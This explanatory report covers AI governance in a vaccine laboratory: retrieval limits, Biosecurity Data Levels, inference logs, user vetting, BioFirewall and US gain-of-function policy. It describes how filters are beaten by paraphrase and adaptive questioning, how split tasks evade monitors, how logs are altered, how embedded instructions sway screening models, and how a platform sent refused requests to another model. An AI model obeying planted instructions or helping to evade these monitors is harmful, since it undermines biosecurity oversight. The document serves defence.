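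Tools can also send information out. The AlphaFold2 and Boltz-2 skills in Claude Science (instructions for running those two protein-structure models) send the user's protein sequences to a public server by default, unless the user supplies certain files. The sequences go from the laboratory's computer to that server without passing through Anthropic. This is normal and useful for published proteins, but it would disclose sequences from an unpublished influenza variant. A list of only the databases the assistant may read would not show this disclosure.

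### Harmless files that become sensitive together

Suppose one file contains the sequences of coded variants, and a spreadsheet lists experimental results under the same codes. Someone with only the sequences does not know which variants matter, while someone with only the results knows that "variant 12" did something unusual but not what its sequence is. An assistant that can read both files could match them in seconds.

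*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can get around document-level permissions by combining information from several documents, and can infer sensitive facts from harmless-looking fragments. It recommends checking permissions again after the search and before the retrieved text reaches the model. This second check could cover the whole set of passages and prevent the model from receiving sequences and experimental results together unless the project has approval for both. It would not control how the model uses the passages it receives. *Permit* (2026) makes this point about document-level rules in general and proposes enforcing permissions while the model generates its answer.

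Limits on combining sources will annoy scientists more than the other restrictions will, because matching sequences to results is a large part of their work. The laboratory could let named projects combine sources in a more secure setting.

### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

A laboratory that separates its data by sensitivity needs a way to decide which data are sensitive. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) addresses this problem. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

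The proposal depends on evidence that training data affect dangerous capabilities. When developers left viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, the model did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and it did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. After researchers fine-tuned it on human virus sequences, it was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

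| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Access | Proposed security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | Open | Monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral sequences and protein structures | Managed access | Access logs, detection of unusual activity, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's stated intent |
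| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade diagnosis | Sequences labelled with their effects; tests of which hosts and tissues a virus can infect | Accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys, watermarks and monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Labelled sequences and laboratory tests of these properties; results from animal studies | Approval of the particular use | As above, plus a trusted research environment, decoy records, protected hardware and checks on typing and cursor patterns |
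| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Labelled sequences and tests of variants with these enhanced properties | Screening before access | As above, plus recorded provenance, facial recognition and shared detection models across institutions |

Several of these measures are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks may not survive editing or laboratory work, and that systems for detecting unusual activity lack good records of normal behaviour. They describe their examples of data as preliminary. They also assume that data on what a virus does are more hazardous than its sequence alone, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will need revision.

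The rules would cover only newly created data. In the American version, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective definitions, such as which virus families and how much data each level covers. The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time, and scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. The proposal is not law. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) finds that the United States has no federal framework for assessing the dual-use risks of biological training data, although members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills in June to designate biological data a strategic national resource.

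### Applying the levels to retrieval

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels for data used to train AI models. Using them to decide what a trained model may look up is an inference from their work, and it is more convincing at some levels than at others.

BDL-1 exists because a large collection of viral sequences can teach a model the general patterns of viruses. Looking up one published sequence does not, so there is little reason to restrict retrieval of BDL-1 data for a model that cannot be retrained. The case for restricting BDL-4 data is stronger for retrieval than for training, because a model may need many examples to learn how viruses become more transmissible, but a single record naming a change that had this effect is useful to anyone who reads it. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this reasoning for text, though it used multiple-choice questions and did not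 test design tools.

On this reading, the vaccine laboratory could leave its published influenza sequences open to the assistant, even though they are the type of data in BDL-1. Its notes on how variants behaved would be at BDL-3, and any record of a variant that spread more easily or evaded immunity better than known strains would be at BDL-4. Many of these notes already exist, so the proposed rules would not cover them, but the laboratory could still use the levels to decide which index a record belongs in.

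### Trusted research environments and output checks

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a trusted research environment, a secure computing space where approved users run their code on the data and can take away only results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already work this way with health records. Both show that the approach can support useful research, but neither has had to handle the large training runs that biological AI may require.

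Many secure research environments follow the "Five Safes" framework, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Users sign agreements that tie their access to particular projects. They work on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection and may install only approved software. The environment holds only the data a project needs. If someone trains a model on highly hazardous data, the model's weights must also stay inside the environment.

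Bloomfield and colleagues propose storing derived features, including embeddings (vectors), instead of raw sequences where possible. Attackers can turn text embeddings back into text, so a laboratory should not assume that embeddings of biological sequences are safe without testing them.

An outside AI model is hard to fit into this arrangement because every prompt that includes a passage from the database sends data out of the environment to the host's servers. The laboratory could run an open-weight model inside the environment, but that model might be less capable and would lack the host's monitoring. Or it could treat the host's servers as part of the environment, with a contract on who can read the data and how long the host keeps them. The laboratory should choose before connecting the variant notes, because it cannot take back a prompt after sending it.

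A reviewer examines what the scientist wants to take out. In health research, the reviewer looks mainly for details that could identify a patient. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a biosecurity check that blocks dangerous sequences, working procedures and advice on enhancing a pathogen. Scientists could take out statistics, or summaries that a reviewer had found too general to act on. For instance, the vaccine laboratory might release a table showing how many candidate proteins remained stable, while keeping the individual variants inside.

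### Summaries can carry restricted facts

AI answers usually summarize their sources, so a check that looks only for copied text will miss much of what they reveal. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a filter that blocked short runs of text from the source documents eliminated longer verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The test used a small model, Qwen3-8B, but the weakness is in the filter, since any model that can paraphrase can reveal a fact without copying the text.

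Filters that look for suspicious requests have gaps. Liu and colleagues cite one that blocked attempts to extract data in English but let through 7.5% of the leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. Stronger protection can make a system much less useful. In one study, a system copied less when it discarded passages whose vectors fell outside a set range of distances from the question, but its score on a standard measure of answer quality fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

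Only 21 of the 118 studies in the survey mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. Others measured whether an owner could prove later that someone had used a database, or whether false documents could corrupt the answers. A supplier may call all of these "protection". The vaccine laboratory should ask for results from tests that use repeated, adaptive questioning, preferably on scientific data like its own.

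Having a person review every answer while a scientist waits would be impractical. It would be better to let approved scientists read the answers inside the environment and review only the files they want to take out. They could still remember a fact or write it down, as they could after reading the original notes. Keeping the most sensitive records out of the assistant's reach is therefore more dependable than trying to recognise their contents in an answer.

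### Much of the information is already public

Critics can fairly question how much a retrieval restriction achieves when anyone can read the papers. The Belfer Center lists the main sequence databases as mostly public and the main protein structure databases as fully public. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that leaving pathogen data out of training would prevent much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that if an AI system can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the tool directly.

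The novices' results on computer-based tasks suggest that an assistant that searches and explains helps people more than search alone. But if the vaccine laboratory blocked its assistant from reading public papers, its scientists could use another assistant at home. The block would make the laboratory's own tool worse and add almost no security.

Retrieval restrictions make most sense for the small collection of unpublished data that nobody outside the laboratory has. The Belfer Center says that a small number of laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens' sequences and functions, under varying controls, so what those laboratories connect to an AI system matters. High-risk data also cannot be recalled once they reach the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

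### Reproducibility and outbreaks

Closed data make it harder for other scientists to check a result. Trusted research environments can help, because an outside team can run its own analysis on the same records, and some environments publish a log of every job. The team still has to get approval, though, and may face a different agreement at every institution. EBRC (2026) proposes a single data-use agreement and a network to connect separate databases under common access rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, because small laboratories could not afford secure computing on the scale AI needs.

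Delay could do the most harm in an outbreak. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the WHO's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exception would be hardest to use well in the early months of a pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Studies of how the virus binds to human cells soon followed, and these might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious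 the outbreak was.

The vaccine laboratory can avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance what will trigger access. For example, when a public-health agency reports human infections with a new influenza strain, the six named scientists could automatically get access to the laboratory's records on related strains for 30 days, and the biosafety officer would review the decision afterwards. This would be safer than publishing the records in a hurry, because the laboratory could withdraw access if the alarm proved false. It would not help scientists elsewhere, who would still need the laboratory to share its data.

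## Inference logs

An inference log is a record of each use of a model. It makes it possible to check what an AI system accessed and how scientists used its answers, which is necessary even when retrieval restrictions limit what the system can access.

Laboratories keep other records that look similar to inference logs. A billing record shows how much computing an account used on a given day, but not what the work was. A laboratory notebook contains what a scientist chose to write down, so it may leave out questions that led nowhere. A security alert describes one event that software rated as suspicious. An inference log also covers ordinary requests, which an investigator needs to judge whether that event was unusual for the scientist involved.

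### What an entry has to contain

After an incident, an investigator will want to know what happened, whether the use was within the approved class, and who must act. A saved conversation helps answer the first question but is little help with the other two.

| Question | What the log needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The named user, time, deployment and version; the full input and output; the documents retrieved and tools used; any block or warning | An investigator can reconstruct the request after the host has replaced the model |
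| Was it within the approved class? | The project, its declared purpose, and the class and permissions in force at that moment | Reviewers can apply the rules of the day, even if the committee has since changed them |
| Who must act? | The deployment's owner, the person who received any flag, their decision and reason, and the deadline for telling others | A flag does not sit in a shared inbox that everyone assumes someone else is reading |

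The approved class is the easiest part of the log to get wrong. If the log only links to the current register entry, and the committee later widens the approved class, an old breach will look like approved use. The log should therefore keep a copy of the approved class as it stood at the time of each use.

Logs can also fail to identify the user. The vaccine laboratory reaches its protein-design model through an API. If all six approved scientists share one access key, the host's records will show only that somebody at the laboratory made a request, so the laboratory has to record which scientist it was. It may have little time to find out afterwards. OpenAI's biology contract, for example, gives customers 24 hours to report suspected misuse.

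### Tool calls by AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of steps in response to one sentence from a scientist. If asked to find more stable versions of a protein, it might search a database, write analysis code, send sequences to a structure-prediction server and start a second agent to summarise papers. A log containing only the scientist's sentence and the final answer would omit nearly all of these steps.

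Each tool call needs its own entry, with the tool's name, what the agent sent and what came back. A shared identifier should link every call, including those by secondary agents, to the person whose request started the work. The entry should also show whether someone approved that step or the agent acted under a standing permission. Without these records, an investigator could not tell whether a scientist deliberately sent unpublished sequences to an outside server or did not know the agent would do so.

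The host cannot supply all of these entries, because some Claude Science skills send sequences straight from the laboratory's computer to a public server. Anthropic's records would not show what was sent, so the laboratory has to record such calls on its own network.

Specialist tools have less ready-made monitoring than chatbots. A taxonomy of safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum describes automated monitoring as common for language models but only theorised for biological tools. The vaccine laboratory's general assistant may therefore come with detailed activity records and its protein-design model with almost none, although the protein-design model is the more sensitive deployment.

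### Detecting altered records

A person who has misused a model has a reason to edit the log. One defence is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone checking the chain can detect the change.

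*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screening system for genome-editing plans and identifies log tampering that the system's hash chain would miss. An administrator who controls both the log and the software that checks it can, for example, rewrite everything from entry 500 onwards and recalculate the hashes. The administrator can also delete the most recent entries undetected, because the shortened chain is still valid.

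The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the administrator's control. The vaccine laboratory could send both to its parent institution's biosafety office every evening. The message would reveal nothing about the research, but if anyone later rewrote that day's entries, the log would no longer match it. A chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every use.

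### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

Logs have to be kept long enough to reveal problems that develop slowly. The vaccine laboratory's host keeps records of the protein-design model for 90 days, but a project can drift from its declared purpose over a longer period. The laboratory might keep full entries until a year after a project ends, then delete the prompts and answers but keep the names, dates, classes and review decisions for longer. Keeping everything indefinitely would help a future investigator, but it would also expose more information if the logs were stolen.

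No law appears to require a laboratory to log its use of biological AI tools as such. Several existing duties come close:

- The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, once the delayed obligations begin. Like the Act's registration duty, this does not extend to biological design.
- The US select agent rules require registered laboratories to keep certain records for three years. These concern dangerous pathogens and toxins and the people with access to them, and do not extend to everything a scientist asks an AI system.
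- American drug regulations require audit trails for certain electronic records, which could cover AI output that a company uses in an application for approval.

European data-protection law also applies to logs that name scientists, because they contain personal data. The institution needs a legal basis for collecting this data and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. Writing down the retention period and the reason for it would help the institution meet both requirements.

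Few people need to read the log. At the vaccine laboratory, the biosafety officer could read flagged entries, and a security administrator could maintain the storage without access to the prompts. The head of the laboratory could receive decisions but should not be able to browse the log, partly because the head may be the person under review. OpenAI lists separation of duties for privileged roles among the basic insider controls it expects of biology customers, and a log is a good place to apply it.

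Each reading of the log should be recorded. Anthropic adopted this practice for customer data it retained under its June 2026 terms, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

Nobody can read every log entry, so a laboratory or host needs a way to choose which ones a person reviews. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a three-tier system modelled on the identity checks and monitoring that banks use against money laundering. They argue that checking content alone works badly in biology because users can get around keyword filters, comparison with known pathogens misses new designs, and no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether a protein will be dangerous. They therefore propose combining content checks with information about the user.

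Under Tier I, institutional gatekeeping, a researcher applies for access through an institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and might look for a biosafety committee or a good record of compliance. Its requirements are stricter for riskier models. Anyone on a government sanctions list or with a conviction under biological weapons laws is ineligible. An institution may sponsor an outside collaborator but is then responsible for that person's conduct. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a model could lose access for all its staff.

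In Tier II (output screening), software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a resemblance that the declared purpose does not explain, the host can freeze the output and log the activity while a person investigates.

In Tier III, behavioural monitoring, the host looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flags, access at unexpected times or a growing gap between the stated research and the actual use. Signals accumulate until they reach a threshold for review, so no single event has to be decisive. Feldman and colleagues insist that a person review the case before the host suspends anyone.

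They illustrate the second tier with two users. One is developing influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that vaccine work explains them, and the researcher carries on. The other has declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes, the small separate genomes inside the structures that supply a cell's energy, but generates similar sequences. The declared purpose doesn't explain them, so the host escalates the review. Because the outputs are much the same, the reviewer needs each user's declaration to interpret the log entry.

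The contrast is persuasive because the two fields are far apart. It is less helpful inside an influenza laboratory, where a stated purpose of "vaccine development" would explain nearly every flag, including one triggered by a scientist designing variants to escape immunity. A reviewer there would have reason to ask questions only if the stated purpose were as narrow as stabilising one protein.

The proposal sensibly divides the work between the host, which can see how people use the model, and the institution, which knows the people. But Feldman and colleagues report no trial of it, and they leave review times and appeals to whoever adopts it, though these would matter a great deal to a scientist whose result is frozen. They also suggest that hosts share lists of banned users so that those users cannot move to another platform. This would make a correct ban more effective, but a mistaken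 one could shut a scientist out of most hosted tools with no agreed way to regain access.

Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that slow, careful misuse by a genuine employee would be hard to detect. The system does not cover models that users run on their own machines.

### Ten concerning requests in 100,000

Serious misuse is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical case, scientists make 100,000 requests, of which 10 are concerning, and a detector catches 90% of the concerning requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 concerning requests and about 1,000 others.

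The detector flags nine of the 10 concerning requests and 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, the reviewers will spend about 168 hours finding nine cases, and by the end they may be dismissing flags out of habit.

Suppose the laboratory first compares each flag with the declared purpose, and this clears 95% of the false ones. About 50 false flags remain, so nine of the 59 flags left are real, or roughly 15%. The reviewers can check them all in about 10 hours and have good reason to take each one seriously.

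| Stage | Truly concerning | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 of 100,000 | None yet | 0.01% |
| After the automatic detector | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After comparison with the declared purpose | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

This calculation generously assumes that the comparison never clears a concerning request. A person planning misuse would have chosen a declared purpose to cover it. If the comparison wrongly cleared three of the nine, six of 56 flags would be real and the laboratory would have missed four of the original 10.

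The 1% rate of false flags is also optimistic for some laboratories. A detector based on resemblance to viral proteins might flag 30% of harmless requests at an influenza laboratory. Even after clearing 95% of those flags, the reviewers would have about 1,500 false flags and nine real ones left. The laboratory would do better to flag departures from a project's normal work, using the triggers in its use classes.

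Looking at patterns over time can help with both problems. One odd request probably means little, but if a scientist's flagged requests increase over a month, someone should talk to them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can spread a harmful task across several accounts, and that monitoring patterns may flag innocent research or intrude on privacy. A person who understands the science should make the final judgement, and should be able to ask the scientist for an explanation first.

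### BioFirewall's signed records and session monitor

Ali and colleagues have built and released BioFirewall, software that does some of this automatically. It checks an AI agent's plan for editing a human genome before the plan goes to a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory. It examines the genetic material to be inserted, its position in the genome, the type of edit, whether future generations could inherit the change, and the scale of the editing. It then allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it. The vaccine laboratory could not use BioFirewall to judge influenza designs, but could adopt its record-keeping methods.

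Every BioFirewall decision comes with a "design passport", a signed record that ties the decision to a hash of the plan. If someone changes the plan afterwards, the passport no longer matches. In the reference set-up, an agent cannot order synthesis without a valid passport showing that BioFirewall allowed that exact plan. The passport can also include the user's access tier, though no tier lets a user override a refusal.

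The signatures can be trusted only if the key that creates them is protected. The released version keeps a development key in the same process as the screening software, so someone who controls that process could forge a passport. Ali and colleagues say a real deployment would need a separate signing service, which they have not built.

BioFirewall also has a session monitor, which uses the log to look for a hazardous plan that an agent has split into requests that each pass the ordinary check. It caught all 120 attacks in the test. Half divided one very large rearrangement into smaller edits, and half divided a piece of genetic material into fragments. Ali and colleagues designed the attacks to exercise the two detection methods they had built, so the result shows that those methods work as intended but gives little information about other kinds of attack. The monitor raised no false alarms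 in the main test, but in some repeat runs it wrongly flagged one in 60 harmless cases involving fragments.

In another test, BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but 280 of them were the same experiment with a different gene name. If all 288 counted as independent tests, the true refusal rate would probably be no higher than 1.03%. Ali and colleagues also calculate this limit with the plans counted as only three independent tests, one for each template, and it rises to 63.2%. The test therefore cannot establish how often the software would obstruct real research.

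A separate classifier for toxin-like proteins, which is not part of the released screen, caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins in testing and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless sequences. At those rates, the hypothetical 100,000 requests would produce about seven true flags and 1,105 false ones. The catch rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%), and the test used safe substitutes for the agents that matter most.

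A general language model may be a poor alternative for reading the log. Ali and colleagues asked five of them to screen protein sequences, and none did so reliably. Three cleared almost every toxin stand-in they assessed. In a different test, two open-weight models often permitted plans they would otherwise have blocked or flagged when the text contained an instruction to do so, although a third never did. A log contains a lot of text written by the people under review, so a language model reading it could be manipulated in the same way.

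### The researchers Anthropic blocked

The most detailed public case of an AI company acting on a suspicious biology request comes from Anthropic's report of September 2026. In May, the company's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic says the application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property, on the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. Such work could contribute to vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

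Although the classifier had already blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further because the application described the research as civilian but placed it at a military institute. Staff discovered that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

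Anthropic blocked a request, banned the accounts, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents from it. Those documents now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

News coverage made the case sound more settled than it is. Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, begins by referring to "bad actors", which goes further than Anthropic's own account of the scientists. In the two cases involving toxins and venoms, the company's formal reason for banning the researchers, rather than suspicion about their biology work, was that they had evaded its regional restrictions.

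Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation or hear the researchers' side. It infers that the chikungunya work went beyond a proposal, but does not establish what anyone did in a laboratory. It also does not say how many innocent biologists its staff investigated, though when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and apparently harmless, even though the company had chosen the group for its suspicious connections.

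### Zero data retention

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the host keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. These contracts appeal to companies with valuable unpublished results, but they also prevent the host from reviewing past prompts and answers. Most customers presumably choose them for ordinary commercial reasons, although the chikungunya platform used one for concealment.

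When a provider keeps no inference logs, it can still run safety checks on each request as it arrives. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and that the company's existing zero-retention checks examine each interaction separately. Those checks would therefore be poorly suited to finding a task that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

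When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for all traffic, even under earlier zero-retention agreements. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, when it announced a test of Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions while keeping zero retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic ended mandatory retention in September after business customers objected. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers hold the records, replaces that rule.

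These designs protect trade secrets better than a central archive would, but they leave more of the investigation to the customer, because a host that receives a warning without the conversation behind it has to ask what happened. This is reasonable when one employee is misusing an honest company's account, but it fails if the institution itself is hiding something.

OpenAI's terms allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Since the change follows the notice, OpenAI may not be able to recover records of the customer's earlier activity.

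The vaccine laboratory should also check which data-retention arrangement it has, because approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself activate zero retention. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats trusted access as the primary safeguard. If a laboratory used such a model with zero retention, its own log might be the only full record of what its scientists asked.

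### Trade secrets, hazardous content and self-censorship

A zero-retention contract prevents the host from keeping a laboratory's secrets, but the laboratory's own log still contains them. The laboratory can reduce the risk of theft by storing the prompts separately from the names and dates, and by encrypting the prompts so that two people must agree to open them. For a large data file, the log could contain a hash and a link to the original instead of another copy. An investigator could then confirm which file the scientist had used, if the laboratory had not deleted it.

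Logs can also accumulate hazardous material. A record of the protein-design model may include dangerous designs that nobody asked for or used, and a record of blocked requests collects the most dangerous ones in one place. The log should be protected at least as well as the most sensitive data it contains. If a scientist's question leads the assistant to retrieve notes on an enhanced influenza variant, the log entry should be as hard to open as the notes. For a blocked output, the laboratory could keep the reason for the block and a hash, and discard the content after the biosafety officer has reviewed it. The officer should wait to discard the content until the time for an appeal has passed, because an appeal would be harder to judge without it.

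Monitoring may change what honest scientists ask. Feldman and colleagues expect users to behave more responsibly if they know that the host can trace their activity. But monitoring could also discourage a junior researcher from asking whether an experiment is dangerous, for fear that the question will look bad. That would be a serious loss, because a laboratory benefits when its staff ask such questions early. It is uncertain how often this happens, and it probably depends on what people have seen happen to colleagues who were flagged.

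The vaccine laboratory could tell its scientists what it logs, who reads the log and what triggers a review, and let them see their own entries. It could also promise not to use the log to measure productivity. When a flag turns out to be harmless, the biosafety officer should close it with a short note that the scientist can read. A scientist who has had two or three of these notes will know that a flag usually just means the officer has a question about the work.

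## Dual-use review of AI-assisted research

If an inference log shows that a project has moved beyond its declared purpose, dual-use reviewers decide whether the new work should continue. They weigh the risk of misuse against the likely benefits. They can approve the project, attach conditions, ask for a safer design or refuse it.

Other reviews have different purposes. An ethics committee protects the people who take part in a study, and a biosafety committee checks that staff can do the work without infecting themselves or releasing an organism. A supplier checks who a customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. The vaccine laboratory's protein-design project could pass all of these reviews, because it has no human volunteers, its early stages involve no live virus, and its scientists are who they claim to be. The institution would still not know whether someone else could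 use the designs to cause harm.

Institutions already reject general approvals for hazardous laboratory work. At the University of Alabama, each biosafety approval covers only one project, and scientists must apply to separate committees if the project also involves human participants, animals or radioactive materials. The argument against relying on a general AI approval is similar, except that a biosafety committee can inspect a room and a list of organisms, while a dual-use committee often has to judge information that does not exist yet.

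### From experiments of concern to the 2024 policy

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies named seven "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The idea drew much more attention in 2011, when two groups submitted papers on modified H5N1 avian influenza viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US biosecurity advisory board first recommended withholding details of the methods, according to the National Academies' workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). A World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of the research's value to public health, and the journals eventually published both.

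A 2012 US policy required federal agencies to review research with 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it could have any of seven effects, revised from the 2004 list. A 2014 policy made research institutions responsible for reviewing such work. Guidance in 2017 added a federal review for research that might produce enhanced pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined these rules. Pannu and colleagues explain that it gave the highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the scientists started with. It also recommended oversight of computational models that could help design such pathogens.

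The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy.

### The policy now in force

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and reviewers no longer start from a list of pathogens. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it could seriously damage society, for example through public health or agriculture, and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

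- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Federal agencies may not fund this research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, where one of these outcomes is possible, but only after a review. Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review entity (a panel of at least five people with life-science expertise) analyse its risks and benefits. An agency considering the project then asks them for a full assessment and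 a risk mitigation plan, and sends both to a single government-wide review body. That body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for certain emergencies and national security work.

The mitigation plan must describe changes to the experiment that will keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not authorise such research, as the research-training provider CITI Program points out.

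Much of this system was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Under NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy itself gives two conflicting deadlines for agency guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). In mid-November Harvard Medical School still listed NIH's guidance as pending. The policy is also inconsistent about who needs a review entity. One passage requires it of institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for dangerous gain-of-function, and another requires it of every institution with federal life-science funding.

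NIH's separate draft biosafety policy has a different purpose. The current NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft would extend oversight to natural disease-causing agents, toxins and other biohazards (NIH, 2026). The public comment period closed on 19 October.

| Document | Status in mid-November 2026 | Purely computational work |
|---|---|---|
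| 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | Replaced in July | Oversight recommended for some models |
| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | In force, with NIH guidance pending | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" |
| Current NIH Guidelines | In force | Outside their scope |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Under consideration | Outside its scope, which is laboratory research with biohazards |

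Microbiologists have criticised the July policy for its breadth. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that shutting down these categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some people who wanted stricter rules are also uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A test based on consequences can catch a dangerous experiment with an unlisted organism, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement than a list does.

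### Designs that nobody has made

The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents. The exception is work involving a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy's restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came from computational work and the result would meet one of the two gain-of-function definitions.

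The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, and every lead scientist who applies for federal funding in the life sciences has to make the written statement. A computational biologist would therefore apparently have to make one even if the work is not prohibited. The biologist could usually report that the work falls outside the policy's definitions, because they cover research "with a biological agent" and a computer file is not an agent.

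A scientist could therefore generate a design for a more transmissible virus, store it and share it with colleagues without triggering federal review, as long as nobody proposed to make the virus. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan had warned a year earlier that AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens.

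Limiting federal review to physical work is defensible, because most computational biology is harmless and reviewing every design project would overwhelm a body that has 90 days for each case. But a dangerous design is easier to copy than a virus, so many people may have it by the time someone proposes an experiment. An institution that wants to review designs earlier has to do so under its own rules.

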